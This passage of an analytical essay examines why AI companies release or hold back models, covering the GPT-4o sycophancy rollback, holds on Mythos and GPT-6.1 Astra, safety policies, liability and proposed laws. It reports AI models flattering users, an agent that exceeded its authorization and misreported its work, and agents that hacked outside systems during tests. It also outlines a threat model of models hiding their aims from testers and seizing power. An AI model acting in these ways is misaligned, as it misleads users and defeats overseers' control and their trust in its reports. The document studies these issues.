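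In November 2025, The New York Times published an account less favorable to OpenAI, based on interviews with employees. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. According to the newspaper, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had complained that the update was too eager to validate users, and employees had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. The newspaper also reported that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If this account is right, the objection was more specific than OpenAI admits, and the gain measured in the test was valuable to a company that sells subscriptions.

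OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. It watched the first reactions for two days and decided on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version during those days. But the fault was close to Schillace's ideal of one that a company can fix later.

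OpenAI could fix the fault that quickly because it was easy to notice. Within hours, users were posting the chatbot's absurdly flattering replies online. If the update had made a few isolated people slightly more dependent on the chatbot over several months, the first weekend's figures might have looked excellent.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and A/B test results look good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked releases. It also added tests for sycophancy.

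### GPT-5.2 and the second code red

Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 to strong reviews. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He postponed work on advertising and several other products so that employees could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That week The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

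OpenAI has confirmed the code red but denies that it determined the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped focus resources on ChatGPT, but that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months. The employees reportedly objected that the model could be better, not that it was dangerous. The case supports the claim that a rival's launch can make executives impatient, but it offers little evidence of how they weigh harm to the public.

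Complaints about OpenAI's pace continued in 2026. Most such complaints are anonymous, but David Robinson made one under his own name when he resigned. His complaint was about the company's general pace, not about executives approving a particular model over an objection.

### What ethics staff tell interviewers

Interview studies cover more ordinary decisions than leaks do. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, published in 2023, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethical concerns into product development. The workers struggled to get attention for these concerns in companies organised around product launches. Their colleagues had numerical goals to meet, and ethical problems are hard to express as numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on to be heard. As a result, those who raised concerns took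 a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

Some former Google employees described the same thing to Bloomberg. One said that managers had discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work", and that doing this work had counted against the employee in a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher, said that people in ethics jobs "were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready", which slows the process down. Two employees said that most ethics reviews of products were voluntary. These accounts fit the second explanation for early release, that companies judge people on delay. They don't cover how the executives who made the final decisions were judged.

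Software engineers outside ethics teams report similar limits. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. Financial insecurity and their employers' incentives often kept them from acting on those concerns. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, found that companies commonly dealt with such problems only under outside pressure, such as bad press. That would leave few people pushing companies to address diffuse harm, since journalists can't easily report a harm that nobody has traced.

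People who work on ethics may overestimate how often their advice was right, just as product managers may overestimate the value of launching on time. None of the three studies examined whether the products launched despite objections later hurt anyone.

### Leaks and missing cases

Most of these accounts reached the public because an employee was unhappy enough to talk to a journalist. People who thought the testing was adequate had less reason to come forward, and those who did talk often saw only part of the decision. The gatekeeper may have given reasons in a meeting they didn't attend, as Gennai's reply suggests. Companies also answer selectively, because their lawyers and investors will read what they say. Several articles about the same leak can look like independent confirmation. The stories on Investing.com and in City AM both repeat the Financial Times's reporting and add no new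 witnesses.

Launches that go wrong also attract far more attention than launches that go well. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch and published a detailed explanation of the one it withdrew. Its testers may have felt uneasy about some of the others too, and if those updates turned out fine, overruling the testers would look more reasonable. Journalists rarely learn of a launch that a company quietly postponed after an objection.

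A company could use its own records to measure how often objections to its releases turn out to be right. It would list every release, note who objected and why, and check each objection a year later, including those that led to a delay. No major AI company has published such a list.

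## AI releases that companies held back

In 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of a finished model it could have sold by about four months, and OpenAI has postponed or shelved three such models since 2019. These cases are the best evidence against a bias toward release, because a company that always put avoiding delay first would not hold back a finished model it could sell. The strength of this evidence depends on what each company gave up by waiting and whether it had other reasons to wait.

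### Three short or cheap delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published a copy. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the nine-month wait cost it no revenue.

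In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model a few days before its planned launch. Sam Altman explained that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI used part of the delay to train copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that they still fell short of its danger threshold, and published the model on 5 August. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released a strong open-weight model on the day Altman announced the delay. But OpenAI earned its money from ChatGPT, so delaying a free model by a few weeks cost it little. Extra testing is also more useful before a release that nobody can undo. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days, which it couldn't have done with published weights.

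Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after its safety team warned Dario Amodei, just before the launch, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that rivals were hurrying out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round valuing the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, though he couldn't have known how long they would delay the release, and he called the decision painful. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

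### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models were far better at hacking than its earlier ones. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April the company announced that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and gave it to selected partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in software. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which thezvi's *AI #172* described as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards.

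The danger posed by Mythos was unusually easy to demonstrate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated break-in to a computer network from start to finish. The paper also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and fix 271 weaknesses before the public could use the model. That was about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

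Customers could still buy Anthropic's Opus models during the hold, including the newer Opus 4.7 by May, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.4 Pro. Governments, rather than developers, caused some of the delays in 2026. AI Futures Notes reports that the United States used export controls to delay Fable and also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In October, Amodei said the hold had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. They included the hold and the company's biological safeguards, which he said are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals mention them to win customers. Amodei was defending his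 company's record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, and he put no figure on it.

Some of the benefit of waiting is easier to see. In October, eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. If no rival offered an equivalent sooner, the hold deprived attackers of some capability for those four months. However, Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

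### How long a head start defenders need

Landolt and colleagues also calculate how long Anthropic should have waited. They treat the decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who breaks into it. The laboratory decides for how many weeks only the defender may use the new model, while the attacker has to work with the previous one.

The defender and the attacker then race over each weakness in the software.

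1. Each of them has to find it.
2. The attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the weakness to break in, and can then attack every week.
3. The defender writes a patch to repair the weakness, tests it and publishes it.
4. Users install the patch gradually over nine weeks. Until they do, the attacker can still break into their systems, and he can also study the patch to work out what the weakness was.

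Each attempt at a step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos imply the following average times for a single weakness if the attacker doesn't learn from the patch.

| Who has Mythos | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender publishes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
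| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When everybody gets Mythos, attackers and defenders both work faster, but attackers gain more because Mythos improved most at writing exploits. Defenders go from a week and a half behind to three weeks behind. When only defenders have it, they are a week and a half ahead.

Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start is 24 weeks when there are two weaknesses to repair. When there is only one, their median estimate is 12 weeks, and most fall between 9 and 15. Anthropic waited about 15 weeks from its first internal use of Mythos to general release, but outside defenders had only about two months, unless some got access before the April announcement. By this calculation, Anthropic gave them too little time.

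The calculation depends heavily on the loss from delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had no data. They assumed that each week of waiting causes a twentieth of the loss caused by a week of attacks on unpatched software. If a week of those attacks counts as 1, a 24-week head start causes a loss of 1.2 and saves the defender 3.48. The laboratory in the game also counts all of the defender's losses as its own. If it counted only a tenth of them, as the company in the office-assistant example did, the head start would be worth only 0.35 to it, less than the 1.2 lost by waiting, so it would not wait 24 weeks.

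The game has no rival laboratories either, so nobody else can give the attacker an equivalent model and end the head start early. Commey's analysis of withheld weights depended on that possibility. The estimates of what each AI model can do came from a panel of five security experts, all simulated by GPT-5.1, so an error in that system could affect the whole panel. The argument for letting defenders go first is more convincing than the number of weeks given for the head start.

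### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a short delay, with restrictions on what users could do. In August 2026, it said the model might have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused some training and internal work while it strengthened its controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI lost some training time, and the restrictions made the model less useful to honest security workers, but the company could still sell it for everything else.

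Holding back its successor was more costly. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model exceeded its authorization and fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

Jain described a trade-off to CBS News. Customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But an agent that keeps looking for a way around obstacles may also get around a deliberate restriction, and this fault stopped the model's release.

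OpenAI's own researchers raised the security concerns that led it to delay the new model, the Associated Press reported (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Their objections succeeded, unlike employees' objections to several other launches. OpenAI's customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement. But Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the AI companies' calls for regulation. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the decision cost.

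### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several delays at once. Some news reports merged them into a single six-week delay of the company's latest model. They were separate decisions:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that this pushed back some launches. He gave no end date.
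- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited staff's use of it while testing continued.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Existing products stayed on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay.

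How much Anthropic gives up by waiting six weeks depends on how far ahead it is. If it were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead. Amodei wrote that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

The actual loss of progress could be smaller or larger. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, so the January training run may use better methods than a November run would have, and the finished model may lose less than six weeks of progress. But WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks without progress would forgo as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

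Besides time, Anthropic gave up some of its capacity to build models. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from model building to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. If Anthropic had only wanted favourable headlines, it could have announced a delay without reassigning so many of the people who build its products.

### Why the companies waited

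A gatekeeper who usually favours release might still hold a model back if people could trace the model's harm to the company, if the company was far enough ahead of competitors to lose little by waiting, or if it gained something from the hold. A hold would also prove little if it was very short or if outsiders couldn't check it. These explanations fit some cases much better than others.

Traceable harm best explains why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so this kind of harm could now be traced to particular companies and dates. OpenAI then shelved Astra for a similar fault, a tendency to exceed its instructions. Anthropic's training pause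 that summer also fits, because it followed two such incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The Mythos hold doesn't fit, because it ended before the disclosures began. The November delays are harder to judge, because Amodei denied that an incident had caused the training delay, but the summer's events had shown Anthropic what weak controls could lead to.

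A company loses less by waiting if its lead is big enough to keep it from falling behind. Anthropic had such a lead with Mythos, if Amodei is right that it was several months ahead. Waiting still used up part of that lead, which was valuable in itself. OpenAI had no obvious lead when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as Opus 5.5 had just gone on sale and Gemini 4 was on the way. In November, Anthropic faced four new models from Google. OpenAI may have been moving more slowly by then, because it had paused training of its most advanced models in late September, but it isn't clear how long the pause lasted.

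Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to hold Mythos back. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that the model was "very expensive" to run and that it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might not have been able to serve Mythos to the public in February even if the model had been harmless. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. For these reasons, the hold probably cost Anthropic less than it otherwise would have, though they don't explain why the company gave cyber defenders access first.

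Amodei argues that caution can benefit a company. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. If Amodei is right, holding back a release helps a company recruit talented staff, which makes up for part of what it loses by waiting. That would give companies an incentive to be cautious, but only for holds that people hear about.

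Publicity could have influenced the timing of the other announcements. OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump and Altman spoke at the company's developer conference. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Anthropic's November announcement came eleven days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or fundraising event, but concedes that nobody can prove this was deliberate. Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that year that almost any announcement would have fallen near one of these events. The company had also disclosed the training delay as a risk to investors before the listing, which seems unlikely to have been a way to attract them.

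The holds differ most in how well outsiders can check them. Mythos is the easiest to check, because Anthropic announced the model in April and didn't offer it to the public until June. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay was too short to prove much. OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't publish the test results behind it. The November training delay is the hardest to check, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

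Mythos is therefore the strongest counterexample. The hold was long and public, it came before the summer's scandals, and the need for computing power only partly explains it. It suggests that a gatekeeper will accept a costly delay when testers can demonstrate a specific danger. The other recent holds fit this pattern, since the companies feared hacking, biological weapons or agents that exceed their instructions. GPT-2 is the only one of these models that a company held back mainly for fear of diffuse harm, and OpenAI had no sales to lose by waiting. None of the cases shows a company giving up substantial revenue to prevent something like the office assistant's untraceable fraud.

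### Models that stay in use inside the company

A company that postpones general release can still use the model itself. AI Futures Notes, a blog from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that this can make a public delay harmful. The group's main worry is that an AI system will seize power, either for itself or for a few people who control it.

1. A company puts a new model to work on AI research before the public can use it.
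2. The model helps to build a more capable successor, and influences what that successor will aim for.
3. If the first model has dangerous aims, the successor may have them too, and may be able to hide them from testers.
4. A check before general release then comes too late, because the company already depends on the system and is under pressure to release it.
5. Meanwhile, outsiders see only older models, so governments and independent researchers have less warning and less chance to respond.

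AI Futures Notes recommends not delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it thinks the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. It also argues that giving access to a small group of partners doesn't provide most of the benefits of public access.

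The post concedes that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that releasing it lets rivals use it in their own research, which may be the largest downside of release. It also concedes that a public delay could be a first step toward limits on internal use. The objection is weakest for hacking by outsiders, the harm that Anthropic said it feared from Mythos, because outsiders can't easily misuse a model they can't access.

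Holding back a release does less to prevent harm that a model causes by itself than harm that its users cause. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests, so a ban on general release would not have stopped them. Internal use also reduces what a company loses by holding back a model, because it gives up sales but keeps much of the model's value for building the next one. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems, and its staff can use an unreleased model for that work.

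Anthropic's November measures partly answer the objection. Delaying the start of pretraining slows development itself, and limiting staff's use of a frontier model reduces the gap between what the company and the public can use. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, a much shorter wait than Amodei wants the law to require. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this as a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

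Fourteen days is short compared with the time models can spend inside the company. If the rule had applied to Mythos from 24 February, Anthropic could still have used the model to develop its successors for about 13 of the 15 weeks before general release. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to check, but thezvi says AI companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

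AI Futures Notes would prefer companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. Anthropic's policy allows the opposite order. While general releases are on hold, staff can start using a new model to build its successor after two weeks, but the public has to wait until Anthropic is satisfied with its misuse classifiers. If the pause lasts for months, the gap between the company's internal models and the public ones could grow.

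## Company rules, laws and proposals that change the balance of costs

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, and OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies have written safety policies, but each can change its own, and both policies take rivals' actions into account. Laws and agreements between companies could make restraint depend less on each company's choices. Some would make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, others would reduce what it loses by waiting, and others would reveal dangers sooner.

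### What the companies' policies allow if rivals are careless

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a competitor clause, but the clauses work differently.

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires for that danger | It must confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
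| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers follow its recommendations for the industry | Nothing looser: it commits itself to following them too | Otherwise only its own, less demanding plans apply |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar protocols | Decline to follow its own | None listed |

Unlike OpenAI's clause, which can only lower its safeguards, Anthropic's can only add to its commitments. But those commitments start from a lower level than they used to. Anthropic's earlier policies required it to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did, and included a commitment to pause, as GovAI notes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company writes that it can't commit to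 doing the latter on its own.

Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This applies the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway to a whole policy instead of a single model. The argument is again stronger for misuse than for a model's own faults.

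Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up its unconditional promise before any rival had forced it to, in case the promise became costly. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and does not appear to have announced any. But rivals can affect its decisions without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group weighs the risk from rivals' models in every review of safeguards. OpenAI doesn't require a special announcement for this, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

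Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Anthropic's change drew a mixed response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company was giving up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable, but he preferred that it do this openly rather than break its promise silently. Tech Trenches wrote that a pledge to slow down only if every rival also slows down "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse.

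In the middle case of the model by Choi and colleagues, each company releases early only because it expects the other to. Two companies that each promised to wait if the other did, and could check on each other, would therefore both wait. This condition is less likely to be met as the number of companies grows. If a company has four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of following the recommendations, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

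The clauses show that companies consider rivals' behaviour when they write their safety rules, but not that a rival has ever caused a particular release. Anthropic postponed its next training run even though its policy didn't require it to. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

### Harms outside the policies

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or nobody can practically repair it.

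The office assistant's wave of fraud would fail several of these tests. It would cost $10 billion, while OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions. Fraud is also an old crime, and victims would lose the money gradually over three years. OpenAI has other policies for less severe harms, but they don't require the reports and committee review that it requires for tracked dangers.

The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the tracked dangers. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with the rest through its usage policies. This may be sensible, since one company can't protect a country from propaganda, but for the same reason no single gatekeeper will be blamed for the harm.

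A company can also rewrite a rule when it is about to apply. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level, so the rewrite was not in itself an evasion. But OpenAI was still deciding what its strictest rule required at a time when the answer would affect a valuable model.

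### Making companies pay for harm

Liability raises the share of harm that the company bears, which is s in the release formula. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when a developer's lack of reasonable care harms them, including by causing emotional distress. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the bill would make developers spend time and money on safeguards that could otherwise go toward keeping America's lead. The bill is intended to make developers spend more on safeguards, so the objection amounts to a claim that those safeguards would be worth less than the lead.

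There is good evidence from the oil and gas industry that companies take more care when they can't escape paying for damage. Texas began requiring producers to post a bond or similar security against environmental damage, which they could otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, found that about 6% of producers left the market, mostly companies with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. An AI company could face a similar requirement to hold insurance, although harm from AI may be harder to trace than a leak from a well, which Texas officials could inspect and whose owner they knew.

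When victims can't trace the harm, the law can in theory compensate by raising the damages in the cases that do reach court. If courts catch one harmful release in ten, making the company pay ten times the damage in that case means it pays, on average, for the harm it causes. For fraud that courts trace once in a thousand cases, the multiplier would be 1,000, and no court would order a company to pay a victim $500,000 for a $500 loss. A larger multiplier also doesn't help when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

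In the passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei supports keeping liability but argues that regulation is also needed. He thinks companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI safety law. Under this standard, victims bear the loss when a company has taken reasonable care and its model still does damage.

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule without tracing any harm, because it only has to prove that the company broke the rule, but the size of the fine matters. A second bill, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, with a fine of $1 million a day for deploying without complying. Suppose the testing would delay the office assistant by six weeks. The company would pay $42 million in fines if it released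 on time and lose $120 million if it waited, so the fine alone would not make it wait, though a court order or a threat to its government contracts might.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed penalties that are tied to a company's worldwide yearly revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such penalties would increase as a company grows, even if it grows twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic recently did. Inflation and growth soon make a fixed sum trivial.

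### Evaluators inside the company

Before a release, an outside evaluator may show what harm a model could do, though she doesn't make the company pay for that harm. Such findings give the gatekeeper firmer evidence than a vague worry, and make the gatekeeper easier to blame for ignoring them.

Some state laws already require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. He had wanted developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought this was no longer enough and called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties.

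In September he went further and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would check whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that they could publish their findings independently, within limits for security and confidentiality. Anthropic let METR in under such an arrangement in October, and in November METR published its finding that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which the company's models improved, which outsiders without such access could not have measured.

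Embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, so they might also see faults that testers have only days to find before a launch. Tests show how the model behaves, but an embedded evaluator could have noticed, for example, that OpenAI was rewarding GPT-4o for pleasing its users.

The reliability of an evaluation depends a lot on who chooses and pays the evaluators. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had long hired their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Those auditors often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report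 falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe, so a company's influence over its auditors could be harder to detect in AI. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor for each company, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it. Companies that can choose their auditor and ignore the result have less reason to fear an audit than the factories in Gujarat did.

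### Waiting together

A company that waits alone can lose customers to a rival. If every company has to wait, each loses only the sales it would have made during that time. A common waiting period therefore reduces the delay cost, c in the release formula.

In the first set of numbers for that formula, a company loses $100 million for each week it waits, and $70 million of this goes to rivals. Without this business stealing, it would lose $30 million a week. The effect of this change can be small or large, depending on how much of the harm the company bears.

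| Share of the harm the company bears | Weeks of testing if it waits alone | Weeks of testing if rivals wait too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 19.0 |

Raising the company's share of the harm from 5% to 40% did not lengthen testing when the company waited alone, but it leads to nearly ten weeks of testing when all companies wait equally long. So liability and coordination may have much more effect together than separately. In this example, the best wait for society is 13.9 weeks, which a company would choose if it bore 60% of the harm and no longer feared its rivals. A company that bore all of the harm would wait too long, because it would still ignore the benefits that users get without paying.

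Amodei wants Congress to impose a common waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a new frontier model to build more capable ones, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Companies could still sell the model to the public during that time. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next and give people time to study the newest one.

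How much the rule would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose that building a successor takes 120 days with the new model's help. If researchers who have to use the previous model work at 80% of that speed, a 60-day wait delays the successor by 12 days. If they work at half the speed, the delay is 30 days. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little while AI contributes modestly to research, and slow them more as AI takes over more of the work, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

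Anthropic's own 14-day wait is shorter because Anthropic is waiting alone. The typical lead at the frontier has been about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days by itself could lose its lead before it began using its best model. If all its rivals waited too, each company would keep roughly the lead it had.

The model in which mandatory delays backfire is not a strong objection to Amodei's proposal. In that model, companies must stop developing a product once they announce it, whereas Amodei would let safety research continue, along with capability research that uses older AI models.

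### Why an agreement between rivals may be illegal

Even without a law, companies could agree to delay releases, but an agreement among competitors about when to launch products resembles a cartel. Courts in antitrust cases have been unsympathetic to the defence that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

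Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduces pollution, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies that agreed on release dates could also agree not to outdo each other's safeguards.

Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, perhaps with governments organising the talks. Sam Altman publicly agreed in September that the companies needed to slow down, but they would still have to agree on a schedule, and they might need an exemption before they could discuss one.

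Amodei also describes a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its makers would need evidence that it had particular safety properties before they could develop it further or deploy it. This would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug approval does. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the burden fell on the people who objected.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

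In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety bill. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could stop a model under the draft:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess each company and its most advanced models. The company may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
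2. If they find an imminent risk of a listed kind, they tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge can do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
5. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

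No other federal department could suspend a model's development or use, and the bill would override some state laws.

The draft would not cover the office assistant, even though the expected wave of fraud is ten times larger than the $1 billion threshold. Fraud is not one of the three listed dangers, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out. Even if Congress added it, a 1-in-50 chance of losses spread over three years would be hard to describe as imminent.

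The draft could also miss harm of a listed kind if the damage were spread over many incidents. Suppose a model helps criminals carry out 100 cyberattacks that cost $50 million each. The total is $5 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the draft takes its threshold from California law. That law, SB 53, requires the damage to arise from a single incident. If Anthropic copied that condition too, the damage from the 100 attacks would not be counted together.

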